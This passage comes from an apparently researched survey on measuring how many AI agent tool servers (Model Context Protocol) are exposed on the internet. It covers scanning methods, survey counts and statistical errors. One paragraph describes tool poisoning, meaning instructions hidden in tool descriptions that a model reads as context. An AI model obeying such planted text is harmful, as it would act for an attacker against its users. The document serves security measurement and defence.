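# Measuring the exposure of AI agents' tool servers: survey methods and the limits on scanning other people's systems

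## What an agent tool server is and what it means for one to be exposed

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to look up a record, send a message or run a command. A tool server is a program that offers such actions to an AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task in steps and chooses its next action as it goes. Tool servers usually use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. With MCP, developers don't have to write a new connection for every pairing of application and tool, and its use has spread fast. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that by July 2026 developers were downloading the standard's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, though downloads are a poor measure of how many servers are running.

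Some tool servers accept requests from anyone on the internet. Whether this matters depends on what the server can do and what it requires from callers before doing it. An outsider can learn only part of each without using the server.

### One request, followed through

The host is the AI application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. For each server it uses, the host creates a client, a component that connects only to that server. The server supplies the actions and the data. It does not receive the whole conversation, which stays with the host in the Model Context Protocol design.

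A server can supply tools, resources or prompts. Tools are functions the model can run. Resources are data it can read, such as a file or a database record, and prompts are reusable templates for instructing it. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the standard's main explainer, gives the example of a database server with tools that run queries, a resource that holds the database's structure and a prompt with a few worked examples.

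The explainer also follows a weather tool from start to finish. An earlier edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), shows the same tool under the message sequence in force until July 2026. Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in San Francisco. The client starts the handshake by sending an "initialize" message with its protocol version, supported features and name. The server replies with the same information about itself. If they have no protocol version in common, the connection should end.

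Next the client requests the tool listing ("tools/list"). The server returns a machine-readable list that gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary prose and a specification of the inputs it accepts. One entry is the weather tool. According to its description, it returns the current weather for any location worldwide. It requires a place name and accepts an optional temperature unit. The host adds this entry to the tools it presents to the model. When the model selects the tool, the client sends a tool call ("tools/call") with "San Francisco" and "imperial" as inputs. The tool's own code runs only at this point. It returns a line of text, 68°F and partly cloudy, which the model uses in its answer.

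A model chooses a tool from its description, without seeing the code. A stranger who reads the server's tool listing also sees the descriptions but not the code. Listing tools and calling them are separate requests, so a server can let anyone list its tools but refuse their calls. A researcher who finds an open listing therefore does not yet know whether the tools are open too.

### Servers that a scan can see and servers that it cannot

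Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) defines two ways for client and server to exchange these messages. With stdio (standard input and output), the client starts the server as a child process on the same computer, and the two pass lines of text to each other through the operating system. Because this needs no network port, internet scans cannot detect such a server, however widely used or capable it is. Researchers can study it only through registries (public directories in which developers list tool servers), published code, or the help of the people who run it.

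The alternative is HTTP, the protocol of the web. The server then runs as an independent program, takes messages at a single web address, and can serve many clients at once. Sentry, a company that helps developers track software errors, runs one for its customers. Internet scans look for these HTTP servers, so even a perfect scan would count only some of the tool servers in use.

A local server does not always use stdio, and some accidental exposure comes from local servers that use HTTP instead. A developer can run one on a laptop for private use. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) recommends that such a server listen only on localhost, the machine's internal address, rather than on all its network interfaces. If it listens on all of them, and the machine has a public address and no firewall in the way, anyone on the internet can reach it, perhaps without the owner's knowledge.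 Listening only on localhost does not fully protect the server. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a malicious web page uses the visitor's own browser to reach a server on the visitor's machine, so servers must check the stated origin of incoming requests. A scan would also miss this route.

### Login rules since 2024

Model Context Protocol (2024), the first version of the specification, left authentication (proving who is calling) and authorization (deciding what the caller may do) out of the core standard. Clients and servers could arrange their own. Model Context Protocol (2025), the March revision, added a framework based on OAuth.

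OAuth lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. Suppose an agent needs to read someone's files through a tool server. The client sends the user to an authorization server, where the user logs in and approves a list of named permissions, called scopes, which might allow reading files but not writing them. The authorization server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to every request. The tool server checks the token before acting on a request. It returns the standard HTTP error 401 if the token is missing or invalid, and 403 if the token is valid but its scopes don't cover the request.

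In June 2025 the maintainers separated the roles more clearly. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), a protected tool server must confirm that each token was issued for it and may not pass that token on to other services. Otherwise a token for one service could give access to another. The November changelog, Model Context Protocol (2025), added a way for clients to request more scopes when a task needs them, which removes one reason to request every scope at the start. The July 2026 revision tightened the checks on which authorization server a reply comes from. It also began to phase out Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client register automatically with an authorization server that has no record of it.

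All of this improves login only for servers that have one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization optional, as it has been since March 2025, and directs stdio servers to take credentials from their environment, which in practice means settings on the user's machine. The HTTP rules are stronger, stating that servers "should" authenticate all connections. In a technical standard, though, "should" is a strong recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason, and only "must" is binding. A server that a survey finds without a login is therefore departing from a recommendation, which may be sensible if the service is meant for the public.

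Live servers also lag behind the specification. Censys, a company that scans the internet and keeps a searchable record of what it finds, reported in its April 2026 survey *MCP Servers on the Internet* that about nine in ten services gave the March 2025 version. Censys took that version for the current one, although two newer revisions were already out. The scan itself may account for part of the share, because client and server negotiate a version and the server's answer can depend on what the scanner offered.

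### The handshake disappears

Scanners had relied on the handshake to recognise an MCP server, but the revision of 28 July 2026 removed it. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the changelog for that revision, every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so a server can handle each request without using stored information from earlier ones. Servers must support a new request, "server/discover", which returns their versions, features and identity. Clients do not have to send it, so the call about the weather in San Francisco can now be the first message the server receives from that client.

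A scanner that sends only the old handshake will therefore miss servers that accept only new-style requests, while one that sends only the new request may fail to recognise older servers. The first problem is probably still small for software built with the official TypeScript kit. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, clients built with the kit still send the old handshake unless the developer chooses otherwise, and the kit's new entry point for HTTP servers accepts both styles by default. But developers can turn off the old style, and presumably more will.

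To tell the two apart, the maintainers recommend trying a new-style request first. If the server returns error 400, the client checks the body of the reply. A recognised new-style error means the server is modern, and after any other reply the client should fall back to "initialize". A 401 or 403 shows only that the server requires a login, not which version it uses. Anyone comparing counts from before and after July 2026 needs to know which opening message each scan sent, because a different message could itself cause a drop in the count.

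Tool listings no longer vary from connection to connection, and servers should return their tools in a fixed order, so a difference between two listings is now somewhat better evidence of drift. Drift occurs when a server's tools or code change under the same name after users have come to trust it.

### Exposed, vulnerable, exploited

An exposed server is a tool server that strangers can reach over the internet, even if it has no flaws and rejects all their requests with a 401 error. A vulnerable server has a flaw that would let someone do something its operator did not intend to allow, and an exploited server is one where someone has already done so.

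A server that is open to the public is not necessarily vulnerable. Censys writes that publicly accessible MCP servers "effectively become unauthenticated RPC endpoints", meaning programs that strangers can operate remotely. This is true only if the operator has not added a login, and Censys did not call any tools to check. A public weather server can work as intended without a login. On a server that runs commands on a company's machine, a missing login is very likely a vulnerability, although the machine may be an empty test system. Censys found one server that advertised production database settings and what looked like numerous API keys (the passwords that programs use), but judged it most likely a decoy or a fabricated test deployment.

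A researcher can establish that a server is exposed from a single reply. Showing that it is vulnerable requires knowing what the tool does and what the operator intended, and a tool listing does not reliably show either. Evidence of exploitation comes from other sources, such as operators' logs, incident reports and decoy servers set up to record who contacts them.

Surveys can rarely prove a vulnerability, so they mostly count signs of weakness. The most obvious sign is missing authentication, meaning that the server requires no credential. The term is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies whether it applies to listing tools, calling them, or both.

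Another sign is overly broad permissions, where a tool or credential allows more than the server's purpose requires. Examples are a weather server with a tool that runs any command, and a reporting tool whose database password also permits deletion. A listing of the server's tools would reveal the command tool but not the password's excess permissions, because clients cannot see the password.

The remaining sign is an unvetted tool description. The model reads descriptions as context, and tool poisoning consists of hiding instructions in a tool's description or name. No step in the message exchange checks whether a description matches what the tool does. MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but its maintainers stress in a March 2026 post that every such label is a hint (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the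 server.

### A ladder of contact

A researcher can establish more about the exposure of someone else's server by interacting with it further, in a series of steps that each go beyond the last.

| Rung | What the researcher does | What reaches the server | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads public records, such as registries and published code | Nothing | What developers have published, running or not |
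| 1 | Queries a scan database | Nothing new | What a server returned when someone else scanned it |
| 2 | Sends a handshake, or the discovery request that replaced it | An ordinary opening message | Whether a live MCP server answers strangers |
| 3 | Requests the tool listing | A request for the catalogue | Tool names, descriptions and inputs, and whether the listing needs a credential |
| 4 | Calls a tool | A request that runs the operator's code | Whether that call needs a credential, and what it returns |
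| 5 | Sends an attack test | Input meant to trigger a flaw | Whether the flaw is there |

A researcher at rung 1 can avoid contacting servers only because someone else has already contacted them. Censys went to rung 3 to collect listings from the 12,520 services it counted in its April survey, and a researcher who queries its records relies on that contact. The set of services counted also depends on the rung, since about 9 percent of those services completed the handshake but advertised no tools, resources or prompts.

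The biggest step is from rung 3 to rung 4. Up to rung 3, the researcher reads what the server returns to any client that asks. A tool call, on rung 4, runs the operator's code, which may send a message, change a record or incur charges. Reading a resource also belongs on rung 4, because it fetches the operator's data. Choosing a tool labelled read-only does not remove the risk, because the label is only a hint from an untrusted server. Before July 2026, the protocol required a client to start at rung 2. A tool call can now be the first message, so only the researcher's restraint keeps a survey on the lower rungs.

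## Internet scans: how live servers are found and confirmed

Tool servers that use HTTP are mixed in with hundreds of millions of other web services, and a survey has to tell them apart. Researchers published five such surveys between 2025 and August 2026, with totals ranging from 640 servers to more than 21,000. Their methods mostly follow the same procedure, with differences in detail. The researcher collects addresses that might belong to tool servers, removes duplicates, sends a handshake to each remaining address, records the tool listing of each server that replies correctly, and checks a sample by hand.

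### What a port scan misses

A port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections. A port scanner tries a port on one address after another and records which addresses accept a connection. The independent security researcher Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that the scanner ZMap can cover the whole IPv4 address space, some four billion addresses, in under an hour. But MCP has no port of its own. Its messages travel over HTTP like those of any website, so an open web port shows only that some web service is there.

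Hostnames are a bigger obstacle. Many websites can share one IP address, so a browser names the site it wants, once while setting up encryption and again in the request. A scanner that knows only the IP address cannot supply that name, so it gets a default page or an error even if a tool server is running behind the same address. Censys could reach 7,697 of the 12,520 services in its April 2026 survey by IP address alone. The other 4,823, or 38.5 percent, required a hostname. The true share may well be higher, since Censys could count these services only if it already knew their hostnames.

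Cloud-hosted projects often share an IP address with others. Padilla points out that platforms such as Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces give each project a public hostname under a shared domain and don't require the project to have a login. Censys found 177 MCP services at one address and 141 at another, and inferred that both were gateways that pass requests on to large pools of servers.

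A scanner that has the right hostname can still send its message to the wrong path. A tool server usually accepts requests at one path, often "/mcp", and the site's home page may be blank or unrelated, so the scanner has to guess. Bitsight, a security-ratings company, tried three standard paths on each candidate (Cruz, *It's 2 AM*). Knostic, which sells access controls for corporate AI, started at the root of each site and tried a longer list of paths if that failed. Both methods miss some servers because operators can choose any path.

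### Collecting candidates

Researchers begin with a shortlist because sending a handshake to every path on every website would take too long. Bitsight's scanning engine tracks hundreds of millions of HTTP addresses, and Cruz judged that testing them all was possible but impractical.

One way to find candidate servers is to search a scan database for fingerprints, which are features of a server's reply that tend to indicate one kind of software. Knostic wrote more than 100 filters for Shodan, covering MCP vocabulary, the format of streamed replies, links to common MCP paths, and the web-server programs that Python developers tend to use. Most of these features are weak evidence alone. Many unrelated sites stream their replies, for example, but far fewer also mention MCP. Knostic refined the filters in rounds, using each batch of results to find new patterns. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026),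 in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched both Shodan and FOFA and excluded ordinary web pages to reduce false matches.

Fingerprints favor servers that resemble the ones researchers already know, because researchers derive the fingerprints from those servers. If an operator removes the identifying headers and picks a generic hostname, the survey misses the server and never sends it a handshake.

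Padilla drew on eleven sources, several of which can supply the hostnames that a scan of IP addresses lacks:

- **Certificate logs.** When a certificate authority issues a certificate for an encrypted website, the certificate normally goes into a public log, with the hostnames it covers. Padilla searched the logs for names that suggest MCP. This can turn up a server that no scanner has visited. It fails where one wildcard certificate covers every name under a domain, as the individual names then don't appear.
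- **Package indexes.** The indexes npm and PyPI distribute code, much of it for servers that run only on a user's own machine. A package's entry also gives its home page and code repository, though, and these sometimes lead to a hosted copy.
- **Code hosts.** Padilla searched GitHub for MCP projects and then read their introductory files for the addresses of running servers. Hugging Face Spaces both stores a project's code and runs it, so a match there is often a candidate in itself.
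- **Registries.** Padilla used Smithery, glama.ai and pulsemcp.com. Developers list servers in them because they want users, so registries are a poor place to look for a server that someone exposed by accident.

The remaining sources were the scan databases Censys, FOFA and Shodan. Padilla included FOFA partly because it covers regions where Western scanners have little coverage. The paper aims to describe what each source contributes, but it does not break down confirmed servers by source. It therefore does not show how many servers the certificate logs added to those already in the scan databases, which would be the most useful figure for designing the next survey.

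Collection of this kind stays on rungs 0 and 1 of the ladder of contact.

### From a candidate to a confirmed server

The sources overlap, so the same server can appear several times. Zhou and colleagues merged entries that shared an IP address and port, while Padilla merged those that shared a hostname and path. A gateway hosting 177 services on a single port would count as one candidate under the address rule and as many as 177 under the hostname rule. A server with two hostnames would count once under the address rule and twice under the hostname rule. Merging by address still leaves some duplicates. When Zhou and colleagues later looked closely at 1,118 of their confirmed servers, they set aside 387 as redundant, for instance because a domain and an IP address led to the same deployment.

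The researcher then attempts the handshake, which moves the survey to rung 2. An ordinary website may also respond to an "initialize" message, so the researcher must decide what counts as a valid reply. Knostic's program checked that the reply used the right message format, repeated the identifier from the request, contained a result and not an error, and described the server. Padilla required a success code, a protocol version and a list of capabilities. Padilla also tried both the current HTTP transport and an older version that sends the server's replies over a separate stream.

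In Bitsight's scan, more than 1,100 addresses sent back what looked like the opening of an old-style MCP stream but returned no valid data when the researchers tried to complete the handshake. All these addresses gave the same session identifier, and those in a sample had hundreds of open ports each. Cruz concluded that they were decoy servers. Bitsight's final count was roughly 1,000 servers, so a survey that stopped at the first reply would have reported about twice as many.

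Strict checks can also exclude real servers, because a server that requires a login may reject the handshake with a 401 error. Padilla kept such addresses on the candidate list but did not add them to the confirmed total. Cruz went further and defined an "exposed" server as one that strangers can reach and that has no authorization, which is narrower than the meaning used here. Zhou and colleagues' total, by contrast, includes 4,740 servers that require some credential.

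To the operator, a survey's handshake is one more unsolicited request. Santander Pelaez (2026) reported scans of this kind in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, based on two weeks of logs from a single small web host chosen because it was ordinary. Researchers can at least identify themselves in the handshake's field for the client's name. Knostic used the field to identify its client as a scanner, but the sample message that Cruz published has only a placeholder there.

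After a valid handshake, the researcher can request the tool listing, which is rung 3. Besides the listing, Padilla recorded each server's transport, apparent login method, response time and a risk score from 0 to 100, calculated partly from the wording of the server's tool descriptions.

Listings also help show which servers are copies of the same software. Censys computed a hash, a short code that changes if its input changes, from the sorted tool names of each service. It found 6,043 services with a unique set of tool names and 5,336 that matched at least one other. One family of 319 had identical tools under different regional names. The 12,520 services therefore represent far fewer separate pieces of software.

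The last step is to check some results by hand. Two members of the Zhou study's team independently reviewed a random 100 of their confirmed servers and found one false positive, a service whose reply resembled an MCP handshake but which had no valid tool interface. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and by a standard calculation the true rate could be as high as about 5 percent, or some 430 of the 7,973 servers. The check also cannot show how many live servers the program rejected by mistake, because the reviewers sampled only servers that had passed.

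### Five surveys, 2025 to 2026

Knostic published the earliest of the five in 2025. Its researchers found 1,862 servers through Shodan, apparently counted after the handshake, but they don't say how many candidates they started with. They picked 119 to verify manually, and all of them returned their tool listing without a credential. This puts the survey on rung 2 for the full set and rung 3 for the sample. The researchers sent no tool calls. In the company's summary, *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg extends the result to every server discovered, which a sample of 119 can't establish. Goldberg also took the modest total as a sign that MCP adoption was still at an early stage.

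Bitsight's survey followed on 11 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Bitsight used its own scans and its large collection of hostnames rather than a public scan database. It completed the handshake and retrieved all the tools on every server it counted, which meets rung 3. It found roughly 1,000 servers, fewer than Knostic had found earlier in the year. The lower count does not show that the number of servers fell, because Bitsight left out any server with a login and tried only three paths.

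Censys had the widest coverage. It scans the whole public IPv4 address space (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*), and for this survey it wrote a dedicated MCP probe, which reached rung 3. It began collecting on 24 April 2026. By 28 April it had found 12,520 services on 8,758 IP addresses in 56 countries, with more than a fifth of them on Amazon's networks. By 6 May it had found over 21,000 services. This rise of two thirds in eight days is much more likely to come from a new probe that was still reaching more of the internet than from growth in MCP. Censys warned that the figures would change quickly as its scanners picked up more.

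Zhou and colleagues reported their results the same month. They searched FOFA and Shodan and had 28,715 candidates after removing duplicates, of which 7,973 passed the handshake. Nearly three of every four candidates failed, which shows how much noise a fingerprint search lets through. Some of those may have been tool servers that had gone offline since FOFA or Shodan last scanned them.

The count of 7,973 needed only rungs 1 and 2 of the ladder, and anyone repeating it could stop there, but the rest of the study is harder to place. Zhou and colleagues also examined a random selection of the servers that required no login, and on one they found that any visitor could query more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names and addresses. They could hardly have established this without a tool call, which is on rung 4, although Padilla describes the study as a check of authentication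 that invoked no tools. They then actively tested the login process on 119 other servers.

Padilla's paper appeared in August 2026 and reports four runs made in July. The first, on 15 July, was a calibration pass with fewer sources, and confirmed 72 servers. The later runs started from more candidates each time:

| Run | Candidates | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 | 4% |
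| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 | 12% |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 | 7% |

The candidate list grew by 18 percent in six days, which Padilla attributes mostly to the sources indexing more material and not to new servers. The number confirmed changed much more, rising and then falling. The headline figure of 640 is the number of different addresses confirmed in at least one of the four runs, not the number of servers live at the same time. The most confirmed in any single run was 464.

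The eleven sources yielded 640 confirmed servers, about 3 percent of the number Censys had reported in May. Padilla calls 640 a lower bound, and the comparison supports that description. Adding sources did not make up for the lack of an internet-wide scan, at least with these sources and this definition of a confirmed server.

Padilla went as far as rung 3 during discovery, and limited itself to three simultaneous connections per domain on the large shared platforms to avoid overloading them. The project then ran attack tests, on rung 5, against 414 of the servers. Its last run was on 24 July, four days before MCP dropped the handshake, so all five surveys relied on the old opening message.

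### Counts from autumn 2026

More recent totals come from directories. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in late September 2026 that the company OX Security had analysed over 15,000 MCP servers. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) gave the exact number as 15,465. Marketplaces had indexed these servers, and some of the entries led to expired domains. The figure is therefore good evidence of what developers had listed, but weaker evidence of what was running.

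On 2 December, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) put the number of remote servers at 8,774, using data from the AllMCPs directory. This is the newest figure, but it comes from an engineer's personal blog and depends on how one directory collects and tests its entries. It is close to the 7,973 that Zhou and colleagues confirmed in May, but this is probably a coincidence because the two figures were produced so differently.

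### Exposed agents that do not depend on MCP

Some people expose the agent itself. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that users run on their own machines and connect to email, calendars and other accounts. They manage it through a control panel in the browser, which by default accepts only local connections. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* identified panels by their page titles and counted 21,639 on the public internet on 31 January 2026, most of which still required a token before a visitor could see or do anything. Censys' count was 85,478 on 7 April (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). The best-sourced recent figure, also from Censys, is more than 54,000 in July 2026 (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI*). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats reports of about 500,000 instances in late March, nearly six times Censys'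 April count. Censys may well undercount, because many operators reportedly reach their panels through tunnels, which are relay services that remove the need for the machine to accept direct connections. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many do so.

Censys also revises its totals. A July preview by Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 IP addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools. The final report in October lowered the July count by 9 percent, to 267,915, although it covered 44 tools. Both versions show growth of just over 60 percent in nine months. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced a newer effort in November, with daily scans for 15 frameworks for agents built for hacking. Abdullahi's *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (2026) puts the number of exposed instances at about 4,200.

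None of these agents belongs in a total of MCP servers. The five surveys that do count MCP servers compare as follows.

| Study | Date | Sources of candidates | Unit counted | Confirmation step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic | 2025 | Shodan | Server | Handshake (rung 2); listing for a sample of 119 (rung 3) | 1,862 |
| Bitsight (Cruz) | December 2025 | Bitsight's own scans and hostname records | Server without authorization | Handshake and listing (rung 3) | Roughly 1,000 |
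| Censys | 28 April 2026, updated 6 May | Its own internet-wide scan | Service, of which one IP address can host many | Handshake and listing (rung 3) | 12,520 on 8,758 IP addresses; later over 21,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | FOFA and Shodan | IP address and port | Handshake (rung 2); 100 checked by hand, 1 false positive | 7,973 from 28,715 candidates |
| Padilla | Runs in July 2026, paper in August | Eleven, including certificate logs, code hosts and registries | Web address (hostname and path) | Handshake over two transports, then listing (rung 3) | 640 over four runs, from up to 4,110 candidates per run |

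## Errors in counting live servers

The five surveys' totals range from 640 to more than 21,000, and growth in MCP cannot explain a gap that wide. Much of the gap comes from differences in what each survey counted and how its scanner worked. Most of these errors can be estimated at least roughly.

### What counts as one server

A survey's total depends on whether it counts services or IP addresses. Censys counted 12,520 services in April 2026, which ran on 30 percent fewer IP addresses because 1,871 of the addresses (21.4 percent) hosted two or more services.

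Counting distinct software lowers the number further. Censys did not publish the number of distinct toolsets, but its comparison of tool names gives an upper limit. Of the 5,336 services (42.6 percent) that matched at least one other, 319 belong to a single family. The remaining 5,017 can form at most 2,508 groups, since every group has at least two members. Adding that family and the 6,043 services with unique toolsets gives at most 8,552 distinct toolsets, and probably far fewer, because some groups are likely to be large.

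The right way to count servers depends on the question. Suppose two companies install the same open-source server and connect it to their own databases. Someone tracing a flaw in the shared code can treat the two as one piece of software. But they are separate deployments, and both operators would need a warning. Neither addresses nor toolsets identify deployments reliably. In the subset that Zhou and colleagues checked by hand, 35 percent of the entries were redundant. If the same share held for all 7,973 entries, about 5,200 would remain. However, the servers in the subset all supported automatic client registration, so they may not be typical.

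Double counting is worse across registries. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected entries from six registries that together advertised 49,658 servers. After merging duplicates and discarding placeholders, inactive copies and projects without working code, they were left with 8,060. That figure still counts published projects, many of which run only on a user's own machine.

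Percentages also depend on whether a survey counts registry entries or hostnames. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,000 remote server entries from the Official MCP Registry, which had 791 different hostnames. They sent each entry an old-style handshake and a new-style discovery request on 24 October 2026 and again on 24 November. In November, 72.9 percent of the entries that gave a usable reply answered only the old handshake. Keeping one entry per hostname lowered this to 68.3 percent.

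### Decoys and empty servers

The apparent leak of production credentials that Censys judged a probable fake covered 18 hosts. That number has little effect on a total of 12,520 services, but it could be most of a narrower count, such as servers that publish live credentials. Roughly 90 services in the same survey advertised a tool whose name suggested command execution, and 18 decoys among those would be a fifth. People who build decoys have a reason to imitate dangerous servers, because these attract attackers, so the categories that look most dangerous are likely to contain the highest share of fakes.

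A stricter handshake check worked for Bitsight, but it does not remove every decoy, because one built with ordinary MCP software will pass any test that a real server passes. The 18 hosts are therefore a minimum count of decoys. Comparing hosts can help, since supposedly private credentials that appear on unrelated machines are probably bait.

Some of the 1,141 services (9.1 percent) that advertised nothing may be unfinished installations, and others may reveal their tools only after a login. Censys also reported 11,379 services with at least one tool. Together the two groups make up all 12,520 services, which is slightly odd. Either no service offered only resources or prompts, or Censys counted some that did as advertising nothing. It makes sense to leave out the 1,141 when counting servers that an agent could use, but not when counting MCP software open to the internet.

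The scanner itself could cause empty listings, because a client declares which features it supports and a server can adjust its tools to match. Wang and colleagues tested this on servers that supported the new protocol by requesting each listing under two different declarations. The tool names matched in all 95 successful pairs of requests in October and all 108 in November. The November result makes a true disagreement rate above 2.7 percent unlikely, at least for the two declarations they tried.

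### When the reply depends on the probe

Many of the services that Censys scanned may have reported the March 2025 protocol version only because the scanner requested it. Censys found that 89.4 percent reported that version and concluded that most services had standardized on it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), which was in force at the time, the client proposes a version in its handshake, and a server that supports that version must reply with the same one. Otherwise the server names another version, preferably its latest. A server that supported all four versions then in existence would therefore report whichever one the scanner requested.

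So the servers may have repeated the version the probe requested. Censys did not publish that version, but it was probably March 2025, because Censys described that version as current and clients are supposed to propose the latest version they support. The other replies fit this reading. The 8.3 percent of servers that reported the original 2024 version look too old to support the March revision. Censys could not explain why a small number of servers (219) reported newer versions, but a server that does not support March 2025 is supposed to reply with a version it does support.

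Wang and colleagues' probe, by contrast, requested the November 2025 protocol version. Of the 523 servers that completed the handshake in November 2026, 338 (65 percent) reported that version and 103 (20 percent) reported March 2025. In the Censys survey, 0.7 percent had reported November 2025. The two scans covered different populations seven months apart, so upgrades may explain part of the difference, but I doubt they explain most of it.

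The 89.4 percent is therefore a rough measure of how many servers could use the March 2025 version, but it is little evidence of the newest version each supported. A server can also answer with March 2025 when it doesn't recognize the version requested. Docs.rs' *pmcp 2.8.0*, the documentation for a Rust library for building servers, lists November 2025 as the latest supported version but March 2025 as the fallback.

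A scanner can reduce the problem by proposing the oldest version in one handshake and the newest in another. It can also send the new discovery request, which returns a list of supported versions. That list may be incomplete: of the 149 servers that answered discovery in November, 123 also completed the old handshake, yet only 37 listed any older version.

A scan that sends only one kind of opening message can miss servers. In the November data from Wang and colleagues, sending only the old handshake would have missed 26 of 549 servers, or just under 5 percent, while sending only the discovery request would have missed 400, or 73 percent.

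A new scanner's count also rises while it is still filling its database, because it is finding servers that already existed. If the early jump in the Censys count had been real growth and had continued at the same rate, there would have been about a million servers by early July.

### False positives and missed servers

Zhou and colleagues found one false positive in their sample of 100, which suggests that about 80 of their 7,973 entries are not MCP servers. A 95 percent confidence interval can show how uncertain this estimate is, given the small sample. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors fails here because it gives a range that starts below zero.

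The exact method, known as Clopper-Pearson, finds each end of the interval separately. Let p be the true false-positive rate:

- At the lower end, a sample of 100 would contain one or more false positives only 2.5 percent of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025 gives p of about 0.03 percent.
- At the upper end, a sample of 100 would contain one or none only 2.5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025 gives p of about 5.4 percent.

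This range implies between 2 and about 434 false positives among the 7,973 servers, which leaves roughly 7,540 to 7,971 real ones. Even an error of 434 would be small compared with the differences between surveys.

The program rejected 20,742 candidates, so it could have missed more servers than it wrongly confirmed. If the reviewers had also checked 100 rejected candidates and found no MCP server, the same method would still allow a miss rate of up to 3.6 percent, or about 750 servers. Checking rejected candidates by hand would therefore be more useful than checking more of the confirmed ones.

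Surveys are known to miss live servers that require a login. In October, 626 of the 1,000 registry entries gave Wang and colleagues a usable reply, and 292 returned a login error. Most of the 292 are probably real MCP servers, since their developers had listed them as such. A survey that counts only servers that complete a handshake would leave them out and could undercount by nearly a third.

The 1,000 entries are a random sample of 31,276, so the 62.6 percent response rate implies that about 19,600 listed endpoints would have answered without a credential in October, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 18,600 to 20,500. This estimate is better founded than most of the survey totals, but it covers only one registry and counts entries rather than deployments.

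Claims about what operators are doing need wider intervals, because one operator's decision can affect dozens of entries. Between October and November, the share of the 1,000 entries with visible support for the new protocol rose from 12.7 to 14.9 percent. Treating every entry as independent puts the rise clearly above zero, but 16 of the 31 entries that newly showed support were under one domain. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole domains instead of single entries, the interval for the change ran from −0.1 to +6.1 percentage points.

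### Servers that vanish between scans

Churn is the share of servers seen in one scan that are missing from the next. Padilla confirmed 464 servers on 21 July 2026 and could not confirm 193 of them three days later, a churn of 41.6 percent. The paper attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as previews, automated test runs and developers' laptops, which surely account for some of the missing servers.

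The study's totals suggest that the scanning changed as well. The four runs recorded 972 sightings of 640 different servers, so 332 sightings were repeats. Servers seen in both of the last two runs account for 271 of those repeats, so the first two runs shared at most 61 servers with the later ones. At least 403 of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July were therefore new to the study, while the run on 24 July added only 25. If the scanning had stayed the same, hundreds of servers would have had to appear in one three-day period and very few in the next. A change in the sources, the probe or the network conditions is a more likely explanation for much of the difference.

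Several things can make a running server look absent. Padilla's scanner allowed ten seconds for a connection, and a host that suspends idle projects may need longer to wake one. A burst of requests can trigger a rate limit. Padilla also ran attack tests on 414 servers, and if any of these took place between the two runs, operators who noticed may have blocked the scanner. The type of failure helps to narrow down the cause:

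| Result of the second scan | Possible causes | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The hostname no longer leads to an address | The operator removed or renamed the site | Look for the same server name and toolset elsewhere |
| The connection times out | The host is asleep, overloaded, offline or blocking the scanner | Retry over several days with a longer time limit |
| Error 429, too many requests | A rate limit | Wait, then send fewer requests |
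| Error 401 or 403 | A new login requirement, or a block | Record the server as live but closed |
| An ordinary web page | The operator removed the server, changed its path or dropped the old handshake | Send the discovery request and check the registry for a new path |

Switching to another network might get around a block that the operator intended. Looking for a recent record of the server in a scan database is a better check, since it requires no further contact.

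Wang and colleagues kept their list of addresses fixed and found much lower churn than Padilla did. Of the 626 entries that gave a usable reply in October, 86 (13.7 percent) did not a month later. One host with an encryption failure accounted for 46 of the 86. Without that host, the loss was 40 of 580, or 6.9 percent. Eight of the 86 had started to return login errors, so they were still running. Registry entries are presumably more stable than previews and laptops, which would explain part of the difference.

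Some servers move to a new address without closing. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of registry entries and found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version (4.2 percent) had moved to a different host under the same name. A survey that identifies servers by address would record each move as one loss and one new server.

### Estimating the servers that nobody saw

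Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many servers two scans both missed. Suppose the first scan finds n1 servers, the second finds n2, and m appear in both. If the second scan is a random sample, the share of it that the first scan had already found, m / n2, should be about the same as the share of the whole population that the first scan found, n1 / N. Solving for N gives:

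N = n1 × n2 / m

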